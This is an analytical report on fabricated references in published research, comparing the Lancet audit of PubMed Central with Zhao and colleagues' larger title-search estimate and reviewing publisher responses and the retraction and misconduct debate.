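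One documented change in the archive's contents is that PubMed Central began to include preprints under a pilot programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed papers from four preprint servers so that this change would not affect their results (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*). They still found a steep rise in PubMed Central, and they found another on arXiv, whose contents don't depend on which journals an index accepts. Indexing therefore probably explains at most a small part of the increase, though the accounts of the *Lancet* audit don't say whether its team removed preprints too.

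### Eleven papers in one surgical journal

The best-described sign of a possible paper mill is a set of 11 papers that two core co-authors published in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references. At the rate for the end of 2025, 11 papers would contain about 0.06 in total, so the 15 must have come from something the papers had in common rather than from chance. The team considered the pattern consistent with a paper mill. The range of subjects is suspicious because few people work on gene-editing diagnostics, vaccines and gut bacteria within a year, and even fewer would publish the results in a surgical journal.

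But two enthusiastic authors using a chatbot could have produced the same pattern, especially if the papers were short reviews or letters that needed no laboratory work. The published accounts omit the type of article and whether the other co-authors changed from paper to paper. Changing co-authors might suggest that someone was selling places on the author list.

Topaz said that batches like this worry him more than any single bad paper. These 15 references make up 0.4% of the audit's total. It is unclear how common such batches are, because the accounts don't give the number of similar groups the team found.

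### Why the audit cannot assign a cause

A reference to a nonexistent clinical trial looks the same whether a chatbot invented it, a paper mill employee made it up, or an author added it to pad the list. The audit had only the published text, and an investigator would need the drafts, the chatbot's logs or at least the author's explanation to tell these causes apart.

In the bowel-surgery article, 12 of 14 references did not exist. When Retraction Watch contacted the author, she said she had submitted the references by mistake. She then supplied two more lists, the first with more nonexistent sources and the second with real references. The printed list may therefore have come from the wrong draft, which no automated check could have suggested. But that explanation relies on the author's word, and she did not establish where the invented entries came from.

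Running the same passage through an LLM again doesn't identify the source of a fabricated reference either. Topaz and colleagues found that LLMs rarely repeat a published fabrication, so investigators can't rely on finding a match.

People could always invent references, so it would help to know how many were fabricated before LLMs. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a nonexistent work attributed to two real education researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva. Papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had already cited it, although it looked like a typical LLM invention.

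The audit starts in January 2023, so it has no true baseline, and the closest it has is its first ten weeks. If papers take at least 100 days from submission to publication, those published before 10 March 2023 were submitted before ChatGPT's release. If papers were also spread evenly over time, as assumed earlier, those weeks include about 147,000 papers with some 60 fabricated references, which is enough to estimate a rough rate.

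The chart shows about the same rate then as in the rest of 2023. This suggests that LLMs added few fabricated references that year, and that most of the roughly 4 per 10,000 papers were false alarms or had older causes. The inference is shaky because some journals publish faster and authors can add references late. The team could settle the question by running its software on papers from 2020 to 2022.

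### Signs of AI-assisted writing

Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence about LLMs than the timing of the rise. They used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to score 127,182 arXiv abstracts from 2020 to 2025 for how strongly their wording suggested AI assistance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers averaged the scores within each subfield and subtracted that subfield's average from before ChatGPT. This corrects for fields where people have always written in a style that detectors associate with LLMs. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing tended to have more nonexistent references (r = 0.441). Differences in AI use statistically account for about a fifth of the variation in nonexistent references between subfields (r² = 0.19).

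Detectors make mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues also used a method that estimates AI use across a whole group of abstracts. It treats the group as a mixture:

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*

*P* describes how often words occur in human-written abstracts, *Q* describes how often they occur in abstracts rewritten by an LLM, and α is the share of abstracts that an LLM has modified. The method finds the α that makes the observed words most likely. It estimates *P* using abstracts from January to October 2022, and *Q* using versions of those abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5.

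Zhao and colleagues found that individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing had a higher rate of nonexistent references. The same association between subfields could have other causes. For example, a fast-growing subfield might have both more AI use and more inexperienced authors, with no link between the two in any given paper. The association between individual papers therefore makes LLMs a much more convincing explanation than the timing alone does.

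The test doesn't prove that the LLM that polished an abstract also supplied the fake reference. Authors who are careless with references may just be more likely to use chatbots. The test covers arXiv, which is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science, while the audit covers biomedicine. It also can't distinguish ordinary authors from paper mills, because a mill's papers would show signs of AI writing too if the mill used an LLM.

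Data on authors have the same weakness. In PubMed Central, last authors on papers with nonexistent references had published 27.4% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, but they had caught up by 2025. Both inexperienced researchers who lean on LLMs and customers of paper mills would fit that description.

Signs of AI writing may no longer help much to distinguish recent papers from one another. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed them. Even if LLMs produced the fabricated references in every affected paper in early 2026, only about one in 250 LLM-assisted papers would have contained one that the audit could detect. Because so few authors have yet to adopt LLMs, any further large rise in fabricated references would have to come from a change in how people use the tools.

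### Since February 2026

The audit's series stops on 18 February 2026, and the team's follow-up paper in September did not extend it. Zhao and colleagues' data end earlier, in August 2025, with the rate still climbing. Neither dataset can show whether the rate has since peaked.

On 28 November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The claim probably comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2 November 2026), which retested 50 well-known findings about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one original study, from 2023, ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews in which 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some others still did.

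Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning the effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. A fabrication rate of 11% would still qualify. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) describes the best models' fabrication rates as at or approaching zero. But Queen and Zou class hallucinations in niche subjects as only "weakened", and many of the audit's fabricated references may come from narrow medical specialties.

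This looks hard to reconcile with the 35.3% fabrication rate that Topaz and colleagues found for models released in 2026. However, the newest model they tested dated from May, and their task was harder. A model writing a literature review can choose works it knows well, but these models had to find a reference for one particular statement. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no real paper that fitted.

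Both studies tested models rather than counting references in published papers. If publication takes 100 to 200 days from submission, papers published in late November 2026 were submitted between mid-May and late August, before the newest models in Queen and Zou's test existed. A paper submitted on 1 October would be published between January and April 2027.

The literature could take longer than that to improve, just as it took longer to get worse than the simple arithmetic predicts. Not everyone uses the best model, either. For each developer with several model sizes in the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references, and one small model, Ministral 3B, fabricated 98.4% of its answers. Authors or paper mills that stick with cheap or outdated tools could keep producing fakes for some time.

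The headline is premature for the published literature. If better models bring the rate down in 2027, that would be strong evidence that LLMs caused the rise, provided the rate also falls in journals that don't yet screen references.

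## Why another audit found far more

On 8 May 2026, the day after the *Lancet* letter appeared, Zhao and colleagues posted a preprint of their own audit of 111 million references. Their estimate for PubMed Central implies about 27 times as many fabricated references per paper as the *Lancet* audit found. Both teams checked references in the archive's open-access subset for titles that belong to no publication. But the *Lancet* team started from PMIDs and classified individual references, while Zhao and colleagues searched for titles and estimated only a total.

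### The four collections

Three of the collections are preprint servers: arXiv, bioRxiv for the life sciences, and SSRN for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth is PubMed Central.

| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44,107,529 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21,183,111 | 0.21% |
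| SSRN | 421,698 | 26,815,043 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19,245,787 | 0.27% |

Badalova and Mayr give these percentages as the rates for 2025, but they are for August alone. The rates were rising, so the average for the year would be different.

To save computing time, Zhao and colleagues took a random 10% of the open-access papers that PubMed Central holds from 2020 to 2025, leaving out preprints. The archive had already split 92.4% of the references into fields such as title and journal. The rest were plain text, which the team ran through a parsing program. The team included references without a PMID but excluded those without a title, which made up 18.2% of references across the four collections.

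### Searching by title

The team searched for each title in a combined index of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large catalogue of academic papers. The search returned the 20 most similar records, and the reference counted as real if any of them passed one of three tests:

- The two titles differ by no more than three single-character edits.
- The longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, which must have at least ten letters or digits.
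- The number of characters to insert or delete, divided by the combined length of both titles, is at most 0.1.

These tests are lenient. The shortened title "Early mobilisation after hip fracture surgery" passes the second because the trial's full title begins with those words. A fabricated version of the full title with "knee" in place of "hip" would also pass. Changing one word into the other takes three deletions and four insertions, and those 7 edits are only 0.04 of the combined length of 183 characters. The music therapy trial would fail all three tests because no real paper has a similar title.

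The team then passed the unmatched references to GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from OpenAI. The model checked whether each one cited a scholarly work, and the team dropped those that didn't, such as news articles, theses, government reports and software manuals. For the rest, the model extracted the title again from the raw text, where available, and the team repeated the search.

In the last step, the team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references still unmatched. They tried the full reference, then the title in quotation marks, then the title without them. They accepted a reference if Scholar had a paper record with a matching title. If Scholar listed the work only because other papers cited it, they required at least three citations or three records containing the exact title, so that a fabricated reference wouldn't count as real just because it appeared in the paper being checked.

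### Subtracting the ordinary errors

Some real works fail every step. Before ChatGPT, a small and fairly stable share of references in each collection went unmatched, mostly because of formatting faults or works that the databases lacked. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as their method's normal error rate and attribute only the increase since then to LLMs:

excess share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from before LLMs

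fabricated references = all references × excess share

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a month's papers contain a million references. If 0.30% are unmatched and the old rate was 0.10%, there are 3,000 unmatched references instead of the 1,000 expected at the old rate. The excess of 2,000, or 0.20% of all references, is the estimate of how many were fabricated.

The calculation doesn't show which 2,000 of the 3,000 references are fabricated, so a publisher couldn't use it to correct individual papers, and it would be unfair to accuse an author based on it. The *Lancet* audit identified fabricated references one by one. About 91% of those it counted really are fabricated, but its count leaves out any it couldn't identify individually.

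In practice, the team estimated the excess with a regression:

*U* = α + ε<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>v</sub> + η

*U* is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one, and α is a constant. ε<sub>t</sub> is the excess share in month *t*, measured from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. γ<sub>v</sub> adjusts separately for each cited journal or other venue, and η is the unexplained remainder.

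The allowance for venues matters because authors cite different journals over time. If 2% of references to one badly indexed journal consistently went unmatched, compared with 0.05% for every other journal, and citations to the bad one grew from 1% to 5% of all references, the overall unmatched share would rise from 0.07% to 0.15% without any fabrication. The regression compares each venue with its own past, so this shift would not count as an increase.

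In PubMed Central, the team noticed that some unmatched references cited real articles in non-English journals, sometimes under a translated title. They therefore excluded any venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This also removes references to journals that an LLM made up, so it probably lowers the estimate.

The method gives 8,140 fabricated references for PubMed Central in August 2025. That figure must cover the whole open-access collection, because the 10% sample has only about 300,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those is about 800. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references across all four collections in 2025. Their data stop in August, so they projected the rest of the year's total by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts.

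### Checking the estimate by hand

The method makes a prediction that people can test. In the made-up example, two-thirds of the unmatched references should be fabricated, so a random 100 of them should include about 67. In general, with *u* for the unmatched share before LLMs,

share of unmatched references that are fabricated = ε / (ε + *u*)

Zhao and colleagues drew 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. Eight students searched the internet for them without LLM-based tools and judged whether each cited work existed. In all four collections, the predicted share fell within the 95% confidence interval of the students' result.

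A sample of 100 is small, and its confidence interval is nearly 20 percentage points wide when the share is near two-thirds. The students also knew the references were suspicious, which may have made them give up searches sooner. But the check would have exposed a large error in the estimate. The team also varied the similarity cut-off and the number of Scholar mentions required, and the rise appeared each time.

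### Both results on one scale

Zhao and colleagues give their result as a share of references, while the *Lancet* audit counts fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The size of the PubMed Central sample is enough to convert one into the other:

19,245,787 references / 374,807 papers = 51.35 references per paper

51.35 × 10,000 × 0.0027 = 1,386 fabricated references per 10,000 papers

1,386 / 51.3 = 27

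The 51.3 in the last line is the *Lancet* audit's rate for October to December 2025, as CIDRAP reports it. It is close to the number of references per paper only by coincidence.

The conversion slightly inflates the higher estimate because it applies 0.27% to every reference, while Zhao and colleagues calculated that share only for academic references with titles. Their monthly count of 8,140 fabricated references avoids this problem. If the subset gains about 66,000 papers a month, as it did on average over the *Lancet* audit's period, that count equals about 1,230 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or 24 times the *Lancet* rate.

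The difference in dates, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller, because the calculation compares August with a later quarter, when the rate was higher. Using all of 2025 for both audits avoids this problem. PubMed Central accounted for 64% of the August estimate across the four collections. The same share of the 2025 estimate of 146,932 would be about 94,000 fabricated references, nearly 40 times the roughly 2,500 that the *Lancet* audit's totals imply for that year. Twenty-seven times is a fair middle figure, but only a rough one.

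The gap is smaller for papers than for references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to 10% of the list, rose by 1.43 percentage points, or 143 papers per 10,000. The *Lancet* audit's rate for 2025 was 21.8 affected papers per 10,000. The PubMed Central increase is six or seven times that rate, and more if we add papers with a larger share of unmatched references.

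### *Nature*'s analysis

In April 2026, *Nature* published a third estimate in an analysis by Naddaf and Quill, *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* Its main finding, as Badalova and Mayr describe it, is that AI may have put invalid references into tens of thousands of works published in 2025. Their summary doesn't include how many publications Naddaf and Quill examined, how they checked the references, or how they extrapolated to the literature as a whole.

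Even so, the headline suggests a higher rate than the *Lancet* audit's. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 affected papers. At one in 458, that would take more than nine million publications, which is higher than most estimates of the world's annual output. At 143 per 10,000, it would take only 1.4 million. *Nature*'s figure is therefore easier to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' findings, although it covers all fields, and "invalid" could include references to real works with wrong details.

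### Different papers or unindexed sources

The two audits drew on nearly the same pool of papers, so sampling explains little of the difference. With about 300,000 references in the August sample, chance would change the estimate by roughly 10%, or somewhat more because fabricated references cluster in the same papers.

An unlucky mix of journals would not explain the gap either. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals into ten groups by how often their papers become highly cited. The rate of fabricated references was highest in the bottom group, lowest in the top group, and between 0.11% and 0.24% across the broad middle. Even 0.11% is about eight times the rate the *Lancet* audit found at the end of 2025, which was 0.013% of the references it checked.

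A more serious possibility is that authors now cite more real works that the databases lack. Zhao and colleagues' method would count any growth in such references since 2022 as fabrication, unless the allowance for venues corrected for it. Indexing delays could produce this growth, since the works cited in 2022 papers have had several years to enter the databases and newer works have had less time.

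The students' check makes this a poor explanation for most of the gap. If the *Lancet* audit had caught every fabricated reference, only about 0.01% of references would be fabricated, and the students should have found at most four among the 100 from PubMed Central. The scale on the chart of their results starts at 40%, so they evidently judged at least 40 or so to be fabricated.

This gives a cautious lower estimate. The excess alone is 0.27% of references, and 40% of that is 0.11%, or about 550 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is still about 11 times the *Lancet* rate. For unindexed works to explain the whole gap, the students would have had to miss nine real papers for every fabricated one.

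Some of the difference may come from how the teams treated garbled titles. If an LLM changes several words of a real title, a title search can fail to find the paper, while the *Lancet* team's language-model screen might clear the same reference as a loose paraphrase. This could affect many references, since nine of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's re-audit were distorted versions of real publications. Zhao and colleagues do not report how the students classified such cases.

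### References without a PMID and unknown recall

The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, while Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51. If fabrication were equally common among references with and without a PMID, the *Lancet* audit's narrower scope would explain only a 1.3-fold difference, leaving a gap of about 21-fold.

But fabricated references are probably much less likely than real ones to carry a PMID. Recall also matters, since the system may have missed fabricated references that did have one. The two combine as follows:

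gap = precision / (share with a PMID × recall among those with a PMID)

With a precision of 91% and a gap of 27, the two numbers in the brackets must multiply to about 0.034. If Zhao and colleagues' estimate is right, these are some of the combinations that would explain the whole gap:

| Recall among references with a PMID | Share of fabricated references with a PMID |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
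| 25% | 13% |
| 4.4% | 77% |

If fabricated references have a PMID as often as references in general, as in the last row, the *Lancet* team's system must have missed more than 95% of the fabricated references it checked. That is hard to believe, because its typical target, an invented title beside the PMID of an unrelated paper, should be easy to spot. The first three rows, in which between one in 30 and one in seven fabricated references have a PMID, are more plausible.

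Strict filtering could still have removed many fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research papers, shows how far a cautious rule can reduce a count. Its software and first checks produced 464 candidates. The researchers then checked these by hand and accepted only 30, in 14 papers, that had verifiably fabricated details. They call the result a conservative lower bound. This roughly 15-fold drop doesn't measure how many fabricated references the rule missed, because many of the rejected candidates were probably real works.

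The gap therefore probably comes mainly from the PMID filter, and partly from missed references and disagreements over garbled titles. The evidence is indirect because nobody has published the share of fabricated references that carry a PMID. The case for a low share rests on how matching software should behave and on the weakness of the other explanations.

Topaz would probably accept that his count is too low. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, quotes him as telling *Nature* that the findings are "conservative underestimates". Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that the true number is more than ten times as high as his count. Topaz's phrase is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the true number is perhaps twice as high.

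A low share would also affect comparisons between publishers. If some publishers' software attaches PMIDs more loosely than others', the *Lancet* audit would find more fabricated references at those publishers even if authors at all publishers invented them equally often.

### How to separate the explanations

The most direct test would start with fabricated references found without using PMIDs. Zhao and colleagues already have some from the students' check of PubMed Central, and the archive's XML shows whether each one has a PMID. A hundred unmatched references are too few for this test, because if 3.4% of the confirmed fabrications had a PMID, that would be only two or three references.

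Counting how many of 1,000 confirmed fabrications have a PMID would show how much of the gap the filter explains. The count would be about 34 if the filter explains the whole gap, about 130 if the *Lancet* system also missed three-quarters of the fabrications it checked, and about 770 if the filter hardly matters. Running the *Lancet* system on the fabrications with a PMID would then measure its recall.

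The reverse comparison would test the higher estimate. Zhao and colleagues' sample should contain roughly a tenth of the papers that the *Lancet* team audited up to August 2025, and with them a couple of hundred of the references that team counted as fabricated. If the title search matched almost none of these references to real works, the two methods would have the same standard for what counts as fabricated and differ only in how many such references they can detect. If it matched many of them, the teams would need to compare the titles one by one, and the disagreement would be partly about what counts as the same title.

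## What publishers had done about the affected papers

During the audit in February 2026, the team also checked whether publishers had acted on the 2,810 affected papers. They used the Retraction Watch Database, a public list made up mainly of retracted papers, and other sources that the published accounts do not name. According to Columbia Nursing, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers. The remaining 1.6% is about 45 papers.

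The accounts do not break those 45 down into corrections, retractions and expressions of concern, which are notices warning readers that a journal has doubts about a paper. They also don't give the reasons, so some journals may have acted over a different fault without noticing the references. The search could also have missed some corrections. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, describe "stealth corrections", in which a journal alters a published article without telling readers. If a journal deleted a fake reference this way on its own website but PubMed Central kept the old version, the audit would have counted that paper as untouched.

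### Why so few papers had drawn a response

Most of the affected papers were still new when the team checked. Based on the yearly estimates given earlier, about 2,100 of the 2,810 came out in 2025 or the first seven weeks of 2026, and about 380 of those were less than two months old.

Journals usually take longer than that. In *谁的锅？* (2026), a Chinese-language overview of such cases, 李想俣 and 梅宝 report that *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain nine months after publishing it. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* took about eight months over a paper on biased algorithms. A population studies journal took only two, but one of the paper's authors had asked for the retraction. If eight months is typical, few papers published after mid-June 2025 could have been acted on by 18 February 2026. At least 1,300 of the affected papers, nearly half, came out after mid-June 2025.

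The age of the papers doesn't fully explain why publishers had acted on so few. About 700 affected papers dated from 2023 and 2024, so their journals had had more than a year to deal with them. Even if all 45 actions concerned these papers, publishers had taken no action on about 94% of them.

Publishers can't act on fake references nobody has noticed, and nobody had searched for them on this scale before the audit. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. The 98.4% figure probably reflects how seldom anyone looked more than how publishers respond to complaints.

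Publishers don't always act on complaints, though. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, a Springer Nature title, published a paper criticising websites where readers comment on research. Readers on one of those sites, PubPeer, soon listed five references in the paper that did not appear to exist. A year later the journal still had not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

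### Whether a fabricated reference calls for retraction

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary *The Lancet* published alongside the audit that journals should retract papers with fabricated references. Anyone who agrees to be an author takes responsibility for the whole paper, and they think retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

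David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the role the reference plays in supporting a study's results. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on fabricated references, but thinks a correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. Since 91% of the affected papers had no more than two, Bauchner and Rivara's rule could lead to thousands of retractions, compared with a few hundred under Topaz's.

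One commenter on the Retraction Watch article defended the strict rule by arguing that a fabricated citation proves the authors never read what they cite. That is often a fair inference, but the *PNAS* commentary is an exception. Its authors told the journal that they had given Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, the PubMed IDs of their references and asked it to turn them into formatted citations, which they did not check. They may well have chosen real papers and then published invented descriptions of them. This is another way a nonexistent title can end up beside a real PubMed ID, since the LLM is given the number and makes up the title.

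Another commenter objected that journals don't automatically retract papers for other serious citation faults, such as citing a study for something it doesn't support. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate, about half of them seriously. At that rate, a paper with 51 references would seriously misrepresent about four of its sources. If journals had to retract every paper with such an error, few papers would remain. Bauchner and Rivara could answer that a reader can at least look up a misrepresented source and find the mistake.

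Deciding by a reference's role is difficult even for Topaz's own example, the urinary-diversion paper with 18 fabricated references. *Comparative analysis of ureteroileal anastomotic stricture rates* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of joining the ureters to a piece of bowel in 46 patients of one surgeon. Signs of a narrowed join appeared in 2 of 18 patients with one technique and none of 28 with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results come from patient records and do not depend on the paper's references.

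The references support other parts of the paper, such as the claim that obesity roughly triples the risk of narrowing, one reason the researchers gave for matching the two groups by body mass. So the fabricated references could undermine the case for the study's design and its comparison with earlier work without changing its main result. Topaz's test, read strictly, might not require retraction. A better argument for retracting the paper may be that so many false references make it hard to trust the parts readers can't check, since the patient data are not public.

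The audit's count doesn't show how many of the 2,810 papers would pass such a test. Hosseini's criticism that the audit treats all references alike matters most here, because a publisher deciding between correction and retraction needs to know what each fabricated reference was there to support. This would be hard to judge with software, but reviewers could do it for 200 affected papers chosen at random and estimate the share with conclusions at risk to within about seven percentage points.

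### When an invented reference might be misconduct

Retracting a paper is separate from finding that a person committed misconduct. US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Fabrication means making up data or results. Citations aren't normally data, but Resnik and Hosseini argue that some fit the US Office of Management and Budget's definition of research data as factual material "necessary to validate research findings".

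Resnik and Hosseini give the example of a systematic review of a drug's side effects. Suppose the review finds that 5 of 100 articles mention a certain reaction, but an LLM invented all five. The finding rests on articles that don't exist, so the reviewer has in effect made up data. The same would apply to a study that counts authors per article if some articles were invented. But in most papers, citations give credit or background, and they regard fake ones as irresponsible but not as misconduct.

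An institution would also have to prove that the author acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The US Public Health Service defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that everyone in research now knows LLMs invent citations, so an author who uses one to write a review without checking the citations is being reckless. An author who checks the citations but misses an invented one, as Topaz did with his own manuscript, is not indifferent to the risk.

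They admit that the idea is new and may seem to stretch the rules, but reply that the rules have to apply to new technology. The objection has some force, because the European definition of research data that they quote as similar to the American one covers documents "other than scientific publications". That wording does not easily support treating a review's cited papers as its data. They also respond to the objection that institutions would be overwhelmed by accusations, saying that they are not asking anyone to search old papers for culprits and that most cases would not qualify. By the earlier estimate, fewer than one in five of the affected papers were reviews, and many reviews cite some works only as background.

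Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the publisher does not automatically class fabricated references as misconduct, because the definition requires intent and the author's institution has to make the finding. Resnik and Hosseini would accept recklessness as well as intent, but they also leave the decision to institutions. Bauchner goes further and, according to 李想俣 and 梅宝, considers making up references misconduct in itself.

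### What the team proposed and how publishers responded

Topaz and his co-authors made four proposals. The first was to check every reference automatically before a paper goes to peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that "the barrier is institutional, not technological", and that it is unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference themselves.

Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends submissions with doubtful references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or substantially affect the manuscript's integrity. PLOS was still "exploring options" for checking all its journals. According to 李想俣 and 梅宝, the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that they use automated tools and had not found a fabricated reference in any paper they had published.

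Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 that the journal would reject a manuscript with inappropriate invented references even after initially accepting it. If the problem seemed common at an institution, the journal might also contact the institution and recommend better training in the use of AI. Kleinert is less confident than Topaz in tools for detecting fake references, because they have trouble with realistic ones, and she puts more weight on editors and reviewers. She also wants publishers to agree on how to handle the cases they find.

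The urinary-diversion paper supports both. It got past an editor and two reviewers, although some of its faults could be found without software. For instance, the text credits a result about a fluorescent dye to "Smith et al. (2023)", but the numbered reference is a 2024 paper by Ahmadi and others.

The paper's publisher, Frontiers, has since described its checks in *生物医学论文引文造假率3年大涨十余倍* (2026), a newspaper interview reposted by 网易. Frontiers added a reference check to its AI review assistant in 2025, and now looks up DOIs in Crossref to find fake references. Of the paper's 33 references, 32 have a DOI, but some of the DOIs plainly don't match the reference. The second reference is listed as a 2023 article in *European Urology*, but its DOI contains "urology.2014". A program that checked only whether the DOI existed could accept a reference like this, so it needs to compare the titles as well.

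Checks tied to peer review can also miss articles that skip it, as many editorials do. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*, a Taylor & Francis title, published an editorial by its own editors with multiple fake references. The publisher retracted it about six months later, after the editors could not explain how the references got there, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

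The other three proposals deal with papers already in print. The team wants indexes such as PubMed to add integrity flags to their records, so that a warning appears wherever someone cites an affected paper. Topaz told 林 that other papers keep citing the affected ones without any warning. The team also wants publishers to screen their past papers, and to correct or retract those whose fabricated references compromise their conclusions. Publishers could start with the audit's results if the team released its list.

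The audit's last proposal is a separate category for fabricated references in research integrity databases. This would take few resources and make the problem easier to track, because journals describe it in many ways.

### Action since May 2026

The urinary-diversion paper is the only affected paper that these accounts identify. Its publisher, Frontiers, said in an *Expression of concern* (2026) dated 30 June that its integrity team was investigating the references and that it would update the notice afterwards. Frontiers also said it had contacted Topaz to exchange information. The paper's corresponding author told the newspaper that he was cooperating with the investigation. The paper includes a declaration that its authors used no generative AI.

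No published account gives a later count for all 2,810 papers, so it is unclear how far the 98.4% figure has fallen. Journals have retracted other biomedical papers at least partly because of their references. The table draws on the *PNAS* case and four retraction notices: *Retraction: Surgery in Space* (2026), *Statement of Retraction: High-frequency hearing loss in chronic kidney disease* (2026), *Retraction: Advanced machine learning-guided optimization platform* (2026) and a *Retraction Note* (2026) on a paper by Xue and Liu.

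| Subject and journal | Published | Retracted | Description of the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil fungi, *Scientific Reports* | August 2021 | June 2026 | ten "could not be confirmed to exist" |
| Ageing brain, *PNAS* | September 2025 | July 2026 | "unverifiable citations" |
| Bacterial toxin, *PLOS One* | not given | July 2026 | eight "unretrievable" |
| Surgery in space, *Experimental Physiology* | June 2025 | August 2026 | 12 of 23 "could not be substantiated" |
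| Hearing and kidney disease, *Renal Failure* | 2025 | October 2026 | several "unable to be verified" |

Some of these papers could be among the 2,810, but outsiders can't tell without the team's list. The soil fungi paper can't be one of them, because it came out in 2021, before the period the audit covered and before ChatGPT.

Some papers had problems besides their references. *PNAS* also objected to an AI-generated figure, and *PLOS One* also objected to an author's affiliation and to references unrelated to the text citing them.

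The *Renal Failure* paper is closer to a test of the dispute over retraction. It reported an original study, so its main results presumably came from patients' hearing tests rather than the literature. Taylor & Francis still retracted it, over the authors' objections, on the ground that valid references are integral to an article's scientific integrity. The publisher gave the same reason in its *Statement of retraction* (2026) for a review of cancer drugs, whose conclusions depend far more on its references. Neither notice discusses the claims that the doubtful references were meant to support. In these two cases, the publisher's reasoning was closer to Bauchner and Rivara's than to Topaz's, but journals that chose a correction instead would have attracted less attention.
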